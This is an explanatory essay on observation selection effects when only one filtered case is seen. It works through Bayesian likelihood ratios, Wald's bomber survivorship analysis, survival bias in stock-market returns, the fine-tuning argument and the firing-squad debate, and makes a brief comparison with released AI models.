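# Observation selection effects when the single observed case was filtered

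## One case that came through a filter

An observation selection effect is a distortion in evidence that arises because the evidence could reach an observer only if some condition held. Such effects occur in samples of every size, from opinion polls to surveys of galaxies. They are hardest to handle when the sample is a single case that nobody could have observed had it turned out otherwise.

Earth is the only planet whose biological history anyone has studied, and if life had failed here, no one would exist to study it. Only one set of values is known for the constants of physics, and if the fine-tuning claim is right, most other values would have produced a universe without observers. When a company releases an AI model, the public sees one finished product, and would not have seen it if training had failed or the results had disappointed the company.

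People conclude from cases like these that life starts easily, that the universe was made for life, or that a training method is safe. To see which of these conclusions the evidence supports, we can start with the ordinary rule for learning from evidence and then account for the filter.

### Prior, likelihood ratio, posterior

The rule is Bayes' theorem. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then

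P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. Statisticians call P(E | H) the "likelihood" of H, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and it measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts what was seen.

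The arithmetic is easier with the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* sets out. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

A shop buys lamps in batches from two factories. One lamp in ten from the careful factory is faulty, and four in ten from the careless one. The careless factory supplies a fifth of the batches, so the prior odds that a new, unmarked batch came from there are 1 to 4. The shopkeeper draws one lamp at random from the batch and finds it faulty. A lamp drawn from a careless-factory batch is four times as likely to be faulty (0.4 against 0.1), so the posterior odds are 4 to 4, and this one lamp has raised the probability from 20% to 50%.

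If each factory has an inspector who throws out every faulty lamp before the batch leaves, the lamp the shopkeeper draws will work whichever factory made it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 20%.

The inspector is a filter, a process that determines which cases can be observed. The selection probability is the chance that a case with given properties passes the filter, which here is 1 for a working lamp and 0 for a faulty one. The base rate is the share of all attempts, seen and unseen, that have a given property. The base rate of faults at the careless factory is therefore still 40%, even though customers never see a faulty lamp. The reference class is the population from which the observed case is treated as drawn. A working lamp seems to be evidence that the factory is good if it is treated as drawn from all lamps made, but it is no evidence if it is treated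 as drawn from all lamps shipped, because every shipped lamp works. A shopkeeper who sees only working lamps and concludes that the factory makes no faulty ones is showing survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it.

Most filters are less strict than the inspector. Bostrom (2013), in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning*, says a selection effect occurs whenever an instrument samples only part of the domain under study, or samples some parts more densely than others. His example is the poll that the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, took before the 1936 presidential election. The survey was large and predicted a big win for the Republican candidate, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The magazine's method was less likely to reach Roosevelt's supporters than his opponents, and *A Primer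 on the Anthropic Principle* adds that bias in who chose to reply made the error worse. Collecting more replies the same way would not have helped, because the error came from voters' unequal chances of being included.

Some writers use "observation selection effect" more narrowly. In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the term covers only effects that come from the preconditions for an observer to exist, which would exclude the 1936 poll. The broader sense, which covers any condition on being observed, is more useful for comparing planets with aircraft and AI models.

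### Wald's missing aircraft

The best-known worked example of a filter comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician who lost his academic position in Austria because he was Jewish, moved to the United States and joined the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which answered technical questions for the American military.

In the popular story, officers see that returning bombers have most of their holes in the fuselage and propose to armour it. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there are the ones that did not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of this story beyond Wald's own memoranda and a few remarks by his colleague W. Allen Wallis. In one remark, which Casselman added in a postscript, Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that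 showed the most hits, which supports the core of the story. Casselman also holds that Wald gave no advice on what to do, but this goes slightly too far, since the last memorandum ends by noting that such results can guide the placement of armour.

Wald's eight memoranda contain algebra and invented data, but no scene with officers. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. The method shows what a person must know to infer what a filter removed.

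Wald's first example has 400 planes going into combat and 380 coming back. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. He assumes that every hit carries the same risk, whatever damage the plane has already taken, and writes q for the chance of surviving one. A plane hit twice then comes back with probability q². So for every plane that returns with two hits, there must have been on average 1/q² planes that took two (counting, as Wald does, the hits that each plane would have taken had the bullets been dummies). All 80 planes that did not come home untouched must have been hit at least once, provided that enemy fire was the only cause of loss. That gives an equation with one unknown:

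32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80.

The solution is q = 0.851, so a single hit brings down about 15% of the planes that receive it. Although nobody examined the wrecks, Wald can also calculate that about 12 of the 20 lost planes fell to their first hit and about 5 to their second.

The fifth memorandum examines where the hits land. This time 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits between them, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is again 0.85. Wald assumes that bullets strike each part of the plane in proportion to the area it exposes to the enemy. He then compares each part's expected share of hits with the share found on the returning planes.

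| Part | Share of exposed area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance of surviving a hit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 0.85 |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 0.98 |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first, times 0.85. Engines make up 27% of the target but have only 19% of the holes in the returning planes, which had twice as many holes in their fuselages. The engine share is low because planes hit in the engine were more likely to go down. On these numbers, engine hits account for about 70% of the hits that brought a plane down, or roughly 29 of the 41 losses.

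Popular versions tend to leave out the same memorandum's warning that the returning planes are not enough by themselves. Wald imagines a plane with two areas, where every hit on the returning aircraft is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal, and the survivors would look the same in both cases. The distribution of hits therefore has to be estimated from other evidence, and Wald suggests the known dispersion of the guns or a trial with dummy bullets. He needed the distribution of cases that entered the filter before he could work out the selection probabilities from those that left it.

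His result also depends on his other assumptions. In the fourth memorandum he assumes that the chance of survival falls by between 10% and 20% with each further hit, and his estimate of the chance of surviving the first hit changes from a single value to a range of 0.844 to 0.974. The data are as complete as in his first example, but the estimate is less precise because he assumes less about how the filter works.

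### From 400 planes to one

Wald's sample was filtered, but he knew how many planes had set out, how many were missing, and how the damage varied among several hundred that returned.

The 380 returning planes could have the same holes as in the first example, with only the number that took off unknown. If hits are harmless (q = 1), 380 took off. If a plane survives a hit 85% of the time, 400 took off. If it survives a hit half the time, 592 took off and 212 were lost. The returning planes are consistent with all three cases, so the equation gives a different survival rate for each assumed fleet size. When the spread of hits over the plane is unknown, Wald can still find a lower limit on how well one part withstands fire by assuming that all the other parts are invulnerable, but even this requires knowing how many planes went into combat.

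Suppose now that we have only one plane, which came back with two holes. If the chance of surviving each hit is 0.9, about five of every six planes hit twice return, and this one is ordinary. If the chance is 0.1, it is the only survivor of about a hundred. The plane would look the same in both cases. Without a second plane to compare it with, we also can't tell whether two holes is many or few, so we know neither the spread of outcomes nor the number of attempts.

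Sampling error makes the problem worse. With 500 planes sent out and 475 returning, Wald's 95% confidence limits for the probability of surviving a hit are 0.801 and 0.912 under the simplest assumptions. That range is fairly wide for a sample of hundreds. Inference from a sample of one depends almost entirely on what people know from other sources: the prior, a theory of how the outcomes come about, and an account of the filter.

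That last item varies a good deal from case to case, because filters differ in who could have seen the failures.

### Who could have seen the failures

With some filters, no one would exist to observe the case if the outcome had not occurred. LessWrong's *Observation selection effect* gives the evolution of intelligence as its example. Had intelligence not evolved on Earth, no one here would be asking about it, so its evolution here does not straightforwardly show that it evolves often or is easy to design. The constants of physics raise the same difficulty. Observers will always find that their own planet and universe produced observers, so information about the failures has to come from theory or from other places.

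Wald's bombers passed a different kind of filter, because a plane had to survive to be examined but the observers' own survival did not depend on it. Ground crews were alive whether or not a given aircraft returned, and they could count the missing planes. Businesses, buildings and financial markets that fail are likewise missing from samples of survivors, but observers can still find out about them. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* raises the possibility that a selection effect lies behind studies in which stocks beat bonds over long periods. A market that collapsed early has no long record to include in such studies, but a historian could still find out what happened to it.

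Sometimes a person does the filtering. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* separates accidental bias, such as small fish slipping through a net, from deliberate bias, such as cherry-picking data or ending a trial when the conclusion looks good. When the bias is deliberate, someone has seen the rejected cases, or could have, and the selection probability depends on what that person wanted to show. Choosing need not be dishonest. According to Casselman, Wald's memoranda reached print after Wallis brought a box of the group's old papers to Phil DePoy at the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy read everything, judged most of it not worth preserving, and saved only the package by Wald. Anyone who now judges the group's work from those eight papers sees only what DePoy kept. A dead planet has no observers to ask, but DePoy could be asked what else was in the box.

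One case can pass several filters in a row. An AI model's training has to finish without breaking down, and then a company has to decide to release the model. An outsider sees the result of both filters and may not know which one removed more models.

The attempt that matters here is the training run, which is one execution of the procedure that fits an AI model to data. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random starting values. The training program feeds it data in a shuffled order and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Running the same procedure with a different seed produces a somewhat different model, and only repeated runs can directly measure how much the models differ.

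Researchers can repeat small runs cheaply, but a run for one of the largest models ties up a great many specialised chips for weeks or months. A developer that already has a usable model gains little commercially by paying for a second run to learn how much the result might have varied, so the computing power usually goes to the next model. Many of the missing repeats were therefore never run, rather than run and kept private. At full scale the developer, like outsiders, may have only one run to learn from.

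## What passing the filter tells you, and what it does not

A case that comes through a filter supplies two pieces of evidence: the fact that a case passed, and the details of the one that did. For any hypothesis H, the probability of getting both is a product:

P(a case passes and has these details | H) = P(a case passes | H) × P(it has these details | a case passed, H).

The full weight of the evidence for one hypothesis over another is the product of two likelihood ratios, one for the case passing the filter and one for the details of the case given that it passed.

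Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, defends a general version of this rule. He writes H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and I for what we know about how the evidence was collected, and uses P(E | H and I) × P(I | H) as the likelihood. He argues against using only the first factor, which is the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis when the method of collection is taken as given.

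That rule is hard to apply because we have to decide how much to take for granted. If we also take for granted that a fishing trip ended with a large fish in the net, the large fish was certain on every hypothesis, and no catch could ever be evidence about a pond. Keeping both factors in the product avoids this problem, because any fact we move out of one factor appears in the other. The two rules agree whenever both hypotheses make the method of collection equally probable.

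### Three ways to come by one success

A cook has a new cake recipe that works either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. She shows a visitor one good cake. How much the visitor learns about the recipe depends on how the cook came to have that cake.

| How the cook came by the good cake | Chance of showing one if the recipe works 90% of the time | Chance if it works 10% of the time | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the better recipe |
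|---|---|---|---|---|
| She named one cake in advance as the test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| She baked until a cake came out right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| She baked ten and would show a good one if there was one | 0.9999... | 0.651 | 1.5 | 61% |

If the baker keeps baking until a cake comes out right, she needs 1.1 attempts on average with the better recipe and ten with the worse one. She eventually succeeds with either, so the visitor was bound to see a good cake and learns nothing about the recipe from it. If she bakes exactly ten, the probability that all ten go wrong and she has nothing to show is 0.1¹⁰ with the better recipe and 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, with the worse one. She is more likely to have a good cake to show with the better recipe, but the ratio of the two probabilities falls from 5.2 with two cakes to 2.4 with five and 1.1 with twenty.

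The cook weakens the evidence by looking at the results before choosing a cake, not by baking ten. If the visitor picks one of the ten blindfolded and it is good, the ratio is 9 again. When the cook chooses, the result can be very strong evidence only if none of the ten cakes is good. A visitor who knows that she baked ten and has nothing to show can then conclude, at odds of about 3.5 billion to one, that the recipe is the worse one.

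If the visitor can count the failures in the bin, they can use the count to compare the recipes. The probability that the first good cake is number n is 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹ with the better recipe and 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ with the worse one. The ratio is 9 if the first cake worked, 1 if it took two and 1/9 if it took three. For a given recipe, two failures followed by a success have the same probability whether the cook meant to stop at the first success or had always planned to bake exactly three, so the cook's plan doesn't affect the ratio. This is an example of the likelihood principle, under which all the evidence in a set of data lies in the likelihoods, so the experimenter's reasons for stopping are irrelevant.

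The principle helps someone who has the whole record, but not someone who has only the published part, as notstatschat's statistics blog post *Broman's Socks and the Nature of Scientific Reporting* (2014) shows. A man named Karl tweeted that the first 11 socks out of his laundry were all different, and Rasmus Bååth used this to estimate how many socks Karl owned. But people could read the tweet only because Karl found the socks remarkable and, probably, because nobody he followed had recently said something similar. A reader has to model those conditions too, because the data include Karl's decision to tweet as well as the socks.

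Readers often don't know which procedure produced the case. KIPAC's *Notes*, teaching material on missing data in astronomy, advise working out whether the incompleteness matters for the question at hand and, if it does, modelling it and averaging over whatever remains unknown. Suppose the visitor thinks the cook is equally likely to have named the cake in advance or to have baked until one worked. The chance of seeing a good cake is then 0.95 with the better recipe (the average of 0.9 and 1) and 0.55 with the worse one, a ratio of about 1.7. This is well below 5, the midpoint between the ratios for the two procedures (9 and 1), because if the recipe is bad, a good cake is itself a sign that she kept baking.

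### The details of a case that passed

Most cases, unlike a cake that is simply good or bad, have further details to learn from, and a filter changes what we should infer from them.

Write θ for the unknown we care about, such as the make-up of a pond, and x for the details of a case. Let p(x|θ) be the probability that an attempt has details x, and s(x) the selection probability for a case with those details. The probability that a single attempt has details x and also passes is p(x|θ)s(x). Adding this up over every possible x gives the overall pass rate, ∫p(x|θ)s(x)dx. Dividing the one by the other gives the probability of the details among the cases that pass:

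p(x | passed, θ) = p(x|θ)s(x) / ∫p(x|θ)s(x)dx.

When we compare two values of θ, the s(x) in the numerator is the same for both and cancels, so we don't need to know how likely the observed case was to pass the filter. But the denominator depends on how likely all the other possible cases would have been to pass, so we do need to know that.

The denominator also cancels if both hypotheses predict the same pass rate, which happens when the filter passes cases at random or selects on a feature whose distribution is the same under both. Otherwise, the denominator changes the strength of the evidence and can reverse the conclusion.

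Suppose a net meets one fish at random on each cast. It always holds medium and large fish, and small ones always slip through. The pond is one of these two:

| | Small fish | Medium fish | Large fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Pond B | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The net holds a large fish. Large fish are six times as common in pond A as in pond B, so a fisher who ignores the mesh gets a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of A. But the net holds 90% of the fish it meets in pond A and only 10% in pond B. Among the fish it holds, a third are large in pond A (30/90) and half are large in pond B (5/10). Given that the net held a fish, finding that it is large slightly favours pond B, with a likelihood ratio of 2/3 for A over B.

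The ratio the fisher should use depends on how many times she cast the net. If she cast once and could have come up empty, passing the filter contributes a ratio of 9 and the details contribute 2/3. These multiply to 6, the same figure she would have reached by ignoring the mesh. If she cast until the net held something, passing contributes nothing and the ratio is 2/3. If she cast ten times and picked one of the held fish at random to show, the ratio is 1.5 × 2/3, or about 1, so the fish is almost no evidence either way.

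Dividing by the pass rate is a mistake when there was a single attempt fixed in advance, because it ignores the evidence that the attempt could have failed and didn't. People who have just learned about survivorship bias may make this mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether passing still counts as evidence when passing means the observer survived. The formula also assumes that nobody ranked the cases that passed. If the fisher shows the biggest fish from ten casts, its size needs a different calculation.

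### Eddington's net

The fishing net example in these discussions comes from the British astronomer Arthur Eddington. In a passage from *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, as quoted on AZ Quotes, a student of fish casts a net into the sea, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills.

If a net lets through everything under two inches, its catch gives no support to the conclusion that no sea creatures are that small, since the catch would have looked the same however many small creatures were in the water. By selecting for size, the net may also indirectly select for how animals breathe, because many of the smallest sea animals have no gills and absorb oxygen through the surface of their bodies. A catch in which every animal has gills is therefore weak evidence that all sea creatures have them. A filter on one feature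 distorts conclusions about any other feature that is correlated with it.

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* contrasts a net that samples a pond at random with one that misses small fish. In both cases a person catches a hundred fish, all more than six inches long. With random sampling, this is strong evidence that few fish in the pond are shorter, because if 3% were, a catch of a hundred would miss them all only about 5% of the time. The same catch has a probability of 1 if the net cannot hold short fish, whatever the pond contains. A single long fish is weak evidence even with random sampling, because catching one would have a probability as low as 5% only if 95% of the fish were short.

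In Kotzen's version of the story, the net catches exactly one fish on each throw, and the question is whether the pond has mostly large fish or mostly small ones. The fisher pulls up a large fish, which looks like evidence for mostly large ones, and then notices that the holes are too big to hold a small fish. If she took the net from a shed without knowing anything about the pond, she was equally likely to use that mesh in either pond. With that net, she was also certain to catch a large fish in either pond, so both likelihood ratios are 1.

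Now give her a net with the same holes whose maker first measured every fish in the pond and then chose a mesh that would hold them all. The selection probability is 1 for every fish that is actually there, so the catch is a fair draw and the ordinary likelihoods apply to it. The mesh is evidence too. If the net would let through anything under six inches, and its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, then no fish in the pond is under six inches. The fisher can work this out before she casts it. (A cautious maker might use a very fine mesh for every pond. The draw would still be fair, but the mesh would be uninformative.)

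In the formula, the selection probability now depends on θ as well as x, so it no longer cancels. Kotzen makes the same point with a research assistant who knows the pond and wants the fisher to catch a fish of the more common size. The assistant brings a net with large holes if most fish are large and one with small holes if most are small. Suppose he picks the intended net nine times in ten. If he brings the net with large holes, that alone gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of most fish being large, and the catch adds nothing. A fisher who took the net for granted would conclude that the trip had taught her nothing about the pond. Kotzen accepts that the evidence here comes from the net rather than the fish, but he argues that what matters is how confident she should be after learning both.

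### The American stock market as a single survivor

Economists have argued for decades about a real case of this kind, the equity premium puzzle. Estimates of future share returns have mostly relied on the record of the United States, where shares have beaten safe investments by more than standard theory can easily explain. Survivorship bias could explain part of this extra return, which economists call the equity premium.

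Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, modeled how survival alone would affect a stock market's record of returns. As Goetzmann (2000) later described the model in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, prices wander randomly around a steady trend, and a market that falls to a fixed floor disappears for good. Anyone who studies only the surviving markets will overestimate the return, and a higher floor makes the error larger.

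In a coin-tossing version, an index starts at 1 and its market closes if the index reaches 0. Each year a fair coin toss moves the index up or down by 1, so the true average gain is zero. After four years, 6 of the 16 equally likely histories have never reached 0. In those six, the index has risen by 1.67 on average, with an average gain of 1 in the first year, 1/3 in each of the next two years and 0 in the fourth. The early gains are larger because an index at 1 has to rise to survive.

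If each move is half as big, 10 of the 16 histories survive and their average gain drops to 0.6. The more volatile market appears to have higher returns, although the expected return in both is zero. Brown and colleagues found both effects in their own model, where survivors had higher returns early in the record than late in it, and there was a spurious link between return and risk. They also found that survival biases tests of whether returns are predictable, so the tests too often reject the hypothesis that prices move at random.

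The model shows that a bias could exist, but the size of the bias depends on how other markets fared. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compiles price records for 39 national markets. Between 1921 and 1996 American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the highest rate in the study, against a median of 0.8% for the other countries. Over 75 years the American rate multiplies an investment by about 23, while the median rate doesn't quite double it. These figures leave out dividends, which according to Goetzmann added more than 2% a year on average in the United States over the last 50 years of the period. An earlier version, *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, had put the two rates at about 5% and 1.5%, a gap of about the same size.

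The median counts every country equally. When Goetzmann weights the markets outside the United States by the size of their economies, their combined growth rate is 3.39%, and the American lead shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to 0.9. Which comparison is better depends on the reference class. The median is better if we treat the United States as one country drawn from a list, and the weighted figure is better if we think of an investor who spread money across the world in proportion to output. The weighted figure seems to me the more natural comparison for a large economy, but neither is simply correct.

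Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, replied that survival explains little of the American return. They derived a mathematical relationship between a market's chance of surviving, judged in advance, and the average bias among survivors. A large bias requires a high probability of failure, higher than they considered realistic given the history of the world's financial markets.

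If closed markets count as 0, the coin-tossing index still averages 1 over all histories, so the survivors' average must be 1 divided by the share that survive. With 6 survivors in 16 it is 2.67, and with 10 in 16 it is 1.6. The same arithmetic limits how much survival can inflate returns in real markets over 75 years, on the harsh assumption that investors in a failed market lose everything. If one market in ten fails, survivors' returns overstate the growth of average wealth by about 0.14 percentage points a year. If half fail, the overstatement is 0.9 points, and if nine in ten fail, it is 3.1. For survival alone to account for the gap between 4.3% and 0.8%, about twelve markets in thirteen would have had to fail.

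This is a strong reply to the claim that survival explains the puzzle, and it takes its failure rate from the history of many markets rather than from the survivor. It does not show that the American record is a fair guide to the future. A market can stay open for 75 years and still return 0.8%, so the United States may have been lucky compared with other markets that also survived. The highest return among 39 markets is probably partly due to luck. Goetzmann comes fairly close to Li and Xu on the main point. He writes that the 0.9-point gap is too small to explain the puzzle, but that forecasts based on past American returns may be too optimistic.

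How far to discount the United States' market record depends on why someone chose to study it. An investor who chose it in 1921, and would have followed it whatever happened, can use the whole record without correcting for survival. An economist who chose it later because of its long and successful history has more reason to make that correction. An investor choosing in 1900 might well have picked Britain, which then had the world's largest stock and bond markets. British returns over the following century were only slightly lower than American ones, which suggests that the correction for large, established markets is modest.

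The selection effect can be much larger for markets that have closed and reopened. Many of the "emerging" markets that became popular with investors in the 1990s had existed long before, but databases often started only from their latest re-emergence. Goetzmann and Jorion found earlier records for 11 of them. Returns averaged 1.3% a year before the markets re-emerged and 23.7% a year afterwards. Goetzmann acknowledges that the economies may have changed, but advises investors to check this before basing forecasts on the later years alone.

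## Fine-tuned constants and the firing squad

Li and Xu could judge how often stock markets fail because historians have records of markets that closed. Nobody has records of failed universes, but some philosophers argue that the values of the physical constants are evidence for a designer over chance. Their premise is the fine-tuning claim, that life is possible only if certain constants lie in narrow ranges.

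One of these constants sets the strength of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, if this force were more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. If it were weaker by a similar amount, few or no elements beyond hydrogen would have formed. Stars can make useful amounts of both carbon and oxygen only if the force is much closer to its actual strength.

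The cosmological constant, which describes the energy density of empty space, is a more extreme case. Theory leads physicists to expect a value at least 10⁵⁰ times the actual one, but galaxies could not form if the constant were more than a few powers of ten larger than it is. The physicist Fred Adams, however, thinks that a considerable range of constants would allow life, and the limit on the cosmological constant loosens if other features of the early universe vary too. Participants in the dispute about selection effects assume that the life-permitting ranges are narrow and argue about what would follow.

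### The argument for design

The argument compares two likelihoods, and it has four premises:

1. The constants have values that permit life (call this L).
2. If nobody chose the values (C, for chance), L was extremely improbable, because the life-permitting range is a tiny part of the range that was possible.
3. If a designer chose them (D), L was more probable than that, since life is something a designer might well want.
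4. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable.

It follows that L favours D over C. Kotzen points out that L need not be probable under design. If a designer had one chance in a thousand of choosing life-permitting values, and chance had one in a billion of producing them, the likelihood ratio would still be a million. The argument does not set the prior odds of design, so someone who began at a billion to one against a designer would end at a thousand to one against. Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, gives a similar argument for the existence of God and notes that even its supporters don't generally offer it as a proof.

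### Sober's objection

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to the way the argument compares likelihoods. In a 2003 essay that Monton quotes, he says we have to take a further fact into account: "We exist, and if we exist the constants must be right." If we add our existence to both hypotheses, we get

P(L | D and we exist) = P(L | C and we exist) = 1.

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the observation favours neither hypothesis. Sober can grant that life-permitting constants were extremely improbable under chance. He objects that nobody could have measured constants that rule out life, just as a fisher whose net can't hold small fish could never have caught one. A contributor to the Peaceful Science forum, in *Does probability refute evolution?*, reports that Sober (2018), in *The Design Argument*, still holds that the selection effect defeats the argument.

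### Twelve marksmen

In *Universes* (1989), the philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds himself alive. Suppose each of twelve marksmen misses by accident one time in a hundred. If their misses are independent, the probability that all twelve miss by accident is (1/100)¹², or 10⁻²⁴. If they agreed to spare him, the probability that they all miss is close to 1. The prisoner can observe only that they missed, because he would be dead if they had hit him.

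Most people judge that a prisoner who survives a firing squad learns something from being alive. Suppose he thought beforehand that there was one chance in a million that the squad meant to spare him. A likelihood ratio of 10²⁴ raises the odds that it did to about 10¹⁸ to 1. If he follows Sober's reasoning, he has to add "I am alive to observe this" to both hypotheses. Both likelihoods then become 1, so he should still think there was only one chance in a million that the squad missed on purpose.

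A guard standing nearby with the same initial opinion doesn't have this problem, because he would have been there to see the prisoner die. He can move to odds of 10¹⁸ to 1. Kotzen thinks this difference counts against Sober's rule, because both men see the prisoner survive and it's implausible that this is evidence for only one of them. Under the rule, they could share everything they know and still disagree by a factor of 10²⁴.

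The prisoner's survival is evidence against twelve independent accidents, but it doesn't establish mercy. He would also have been sure to survive if someone had loaded the rifles with blanks, so how he divides his confidence between mercy and blanks depends on how likely each was beforehand. The constants leave a similar choice open, because some universe would also be likely to permit life if there were a great many universes with different constants.

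Sober has responded to the firing squad example in more than one way. In the 2003 essay, according to Monton, he agreed that the prisoner should become more confident that the squad meant to miss, because we have "frequency data and our general knowledge of human behavior" about firing squads and nothing comparable about universes. Someone with records of past executions might find, for example, that squads had deliberately spared nearly every prisoner who survived. A survivor could use that frequency without asking how probable his own survival had been.

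This does separate the two cases, but the difference is that we know more about executions than about universes. The same lack of data would affect an argument about a constant unrelated to life, so the problem isn't specific to selection effects. Monton also denies that the argument needs frequencies. He treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and people often have reasonable degrees of belief about things that have happened only once.

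Sober has also treated the two cases alike. According to Weisberg's *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), Sober holds that selection effects are present in everyday cases as well as in cosmology. Weisberg replies that this view commits Sober to rejecting inferences that are "patently correct".

Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) points to a difference in timing between the firing squad and fine-tuning. In a note, Sober takes the fine-tuning argument to assume that the constants never change while the universe lasts. If chance could make them right for life one moment and wrong the next, he allows that design might have the higher likelihood, but he denies this for unchanging constants. The prisoner's case resembles the changing constants because he was alive before the squad fired and could have died a moment later. He can therefore take his earlier existence for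 granted and treat his survival as new information. Observers of unchanging constants can't do this, because nobody was alive before the constants had their values.

Kotzen answers this kind of point with a case in which the person wasn't there beforehand. Doctors put a newly fertilised egg in a dish and then either stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. Years later, the woman who grew from that egg hears the story. Suppose nine eggs in ten survive careful storage and one in a hundred survives being thrown around. Her existence seems to be good evidence that the doctors were careful, with a likelihood ratio of 90, although she could never have waited to see whether she would survive. Replying that the egg was already her doesn't help the objection, which is about what observers can observe, because an egg observes nothing.

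A defender of Sober could still deny that the woman or the prisoner learns anything. Kotzen accepts that this position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because it implies that a person's own existence could never be evidence for or against anything.

### Where to count one's own existence

Weisberg rejects Sober's premise that our existence itself belongs in the background information. According to Kotzen, Weisberg would hold fixed only conditional statements about what a person could not have observed. For the prisoner, this would be "if a shot hits me, I will not be here to notice". He knew this before the squad fired, and it is true whatever the squad intended. It also leaves open whether he will survive, so his chance of living to observe twelve misses is still 10⁻²⁴ if the squad is trying to kill him. Likewise, we can hold fixed that nobody would observe the constants if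 they ruled out life, without changing either likelihood in the design argument.

Kotzen is willing to put it there. He rejects the assumption that we can then ignore how probable our existence was under each hypothesis. With both factors included, the odds form of Bayes' theorem is

P(D | L and we exist) / P(C | L and we exist) = [P(L | D and we exist) / P(L | C and we exist)] × [P(we exist | D) / P(we exist | C)] × [P(D) / P(C)].

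Sober is right that the first ratio on the right-hand side is 1. But the second is large if life was much more probable under design, and in the firing squad case the corresponding ratio is 10²⁴. Kotzen's fisher was certain to catch something whichever pond she was fishing, whereas a single universe could have had no observers.

The last two ratios multiply to P(D | we exist) / P(C | we exist), the odds on design given our existence but before considering the constants. We can therefore treat our existence as given throughout and get the same answer, provided the prior also takes it into account. The prisoner would then start from odds of 10¹⁸ to 1 that the squad meant to miss. He goes wrong if he removes his survival from the likelihoods but keeps the one-in-a-million prior he had before the shots.

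Monton tests Sober's rule on an example in which the evidence is the existence of a life-permitting universe. A closed box in front of you contains either a black ball or a white one, and you think the two are equally likely. God then tells you that he picked a random whole number from 1 to 20 to decide both the colour of the ball and whether to create a life-permitting universe.

| Number | Universe | Ball |
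|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | does not permit life | black |
| 10 | does not permit life | white |
| 11 to 19 | permits life | white |
| 20 | permits life | black |

Since the universe permits life, the number was between 11 and 20. The ball is white for nine of those ten numbers, so you should now be 90% sure that it is white. The fact that the universe permits life has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of white, even though you could never have observed a universe that did not. If you added your existence to both hypotheses and kept your original prior, you would stay at 50%, which is clearly wrong. Monton argues that the shift to 90% requires both what God said and the existence of life, because someone who heard about the numbers without knowing that the universe permits life would also stay at 50%. He therefore rejects the inference from "we could not have observed anything else" to "this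 is not evidence".

Together, these cases strongly support the view that our own existence can be evidence and that we should count it exactly once, in either the prior or the likelihood. However, Kotzen says that hypotheses involving many observers raise further problems. He claims only that this objection to the argument for design fails, not that the argument succeeds.

### Evidence that everyone already had

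The opposite mistake is to count our existence twice. People knew that they were alive long before anyone measured a physical constant, and most already had an opinion about God. If someone is already certain of L, then P(L) = 1 and P(L | D) = 1, so Bayes' theorem gives P(D | L) = P(D). The observation of L then apparently can't change the probability they assign to D.

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it also arises where there is no selection effect. Before Einstein proposed general relativity, astronomers already knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts over time, and they still counted this shift as support for his theory. An argument that rules out L as evidence because we were already certain of it would also rule out Mercury's shift.

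Kotzen avoids the problem by reading P(L | C) as the objective probability that chance would produce such constants, regardless of what anyone now knows. Monton uses degrees of belief, so he needs another solution. He has people imagine that they are not certain of L and work out the probability they would then give to God's existence, which he calls an "ur-probability". They then update on L in the ordinary way. If L is more probable given God than without God, the result is higher than the ur-probability.

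Monton thinks this is the best version of the argument but finds a gap in it. To persuade someone, the argument has to raise the probability that God exists above the one that person assigned before hearing about the constants, which may be well above the ur-probability. Christians believe in God partly because of biblical accounts of Jesus, who could not have lived in a universe that did not permit life. Other believers point to the human eye or to consciousness. To reach an ur-probability, they all have to set this evidence aside.

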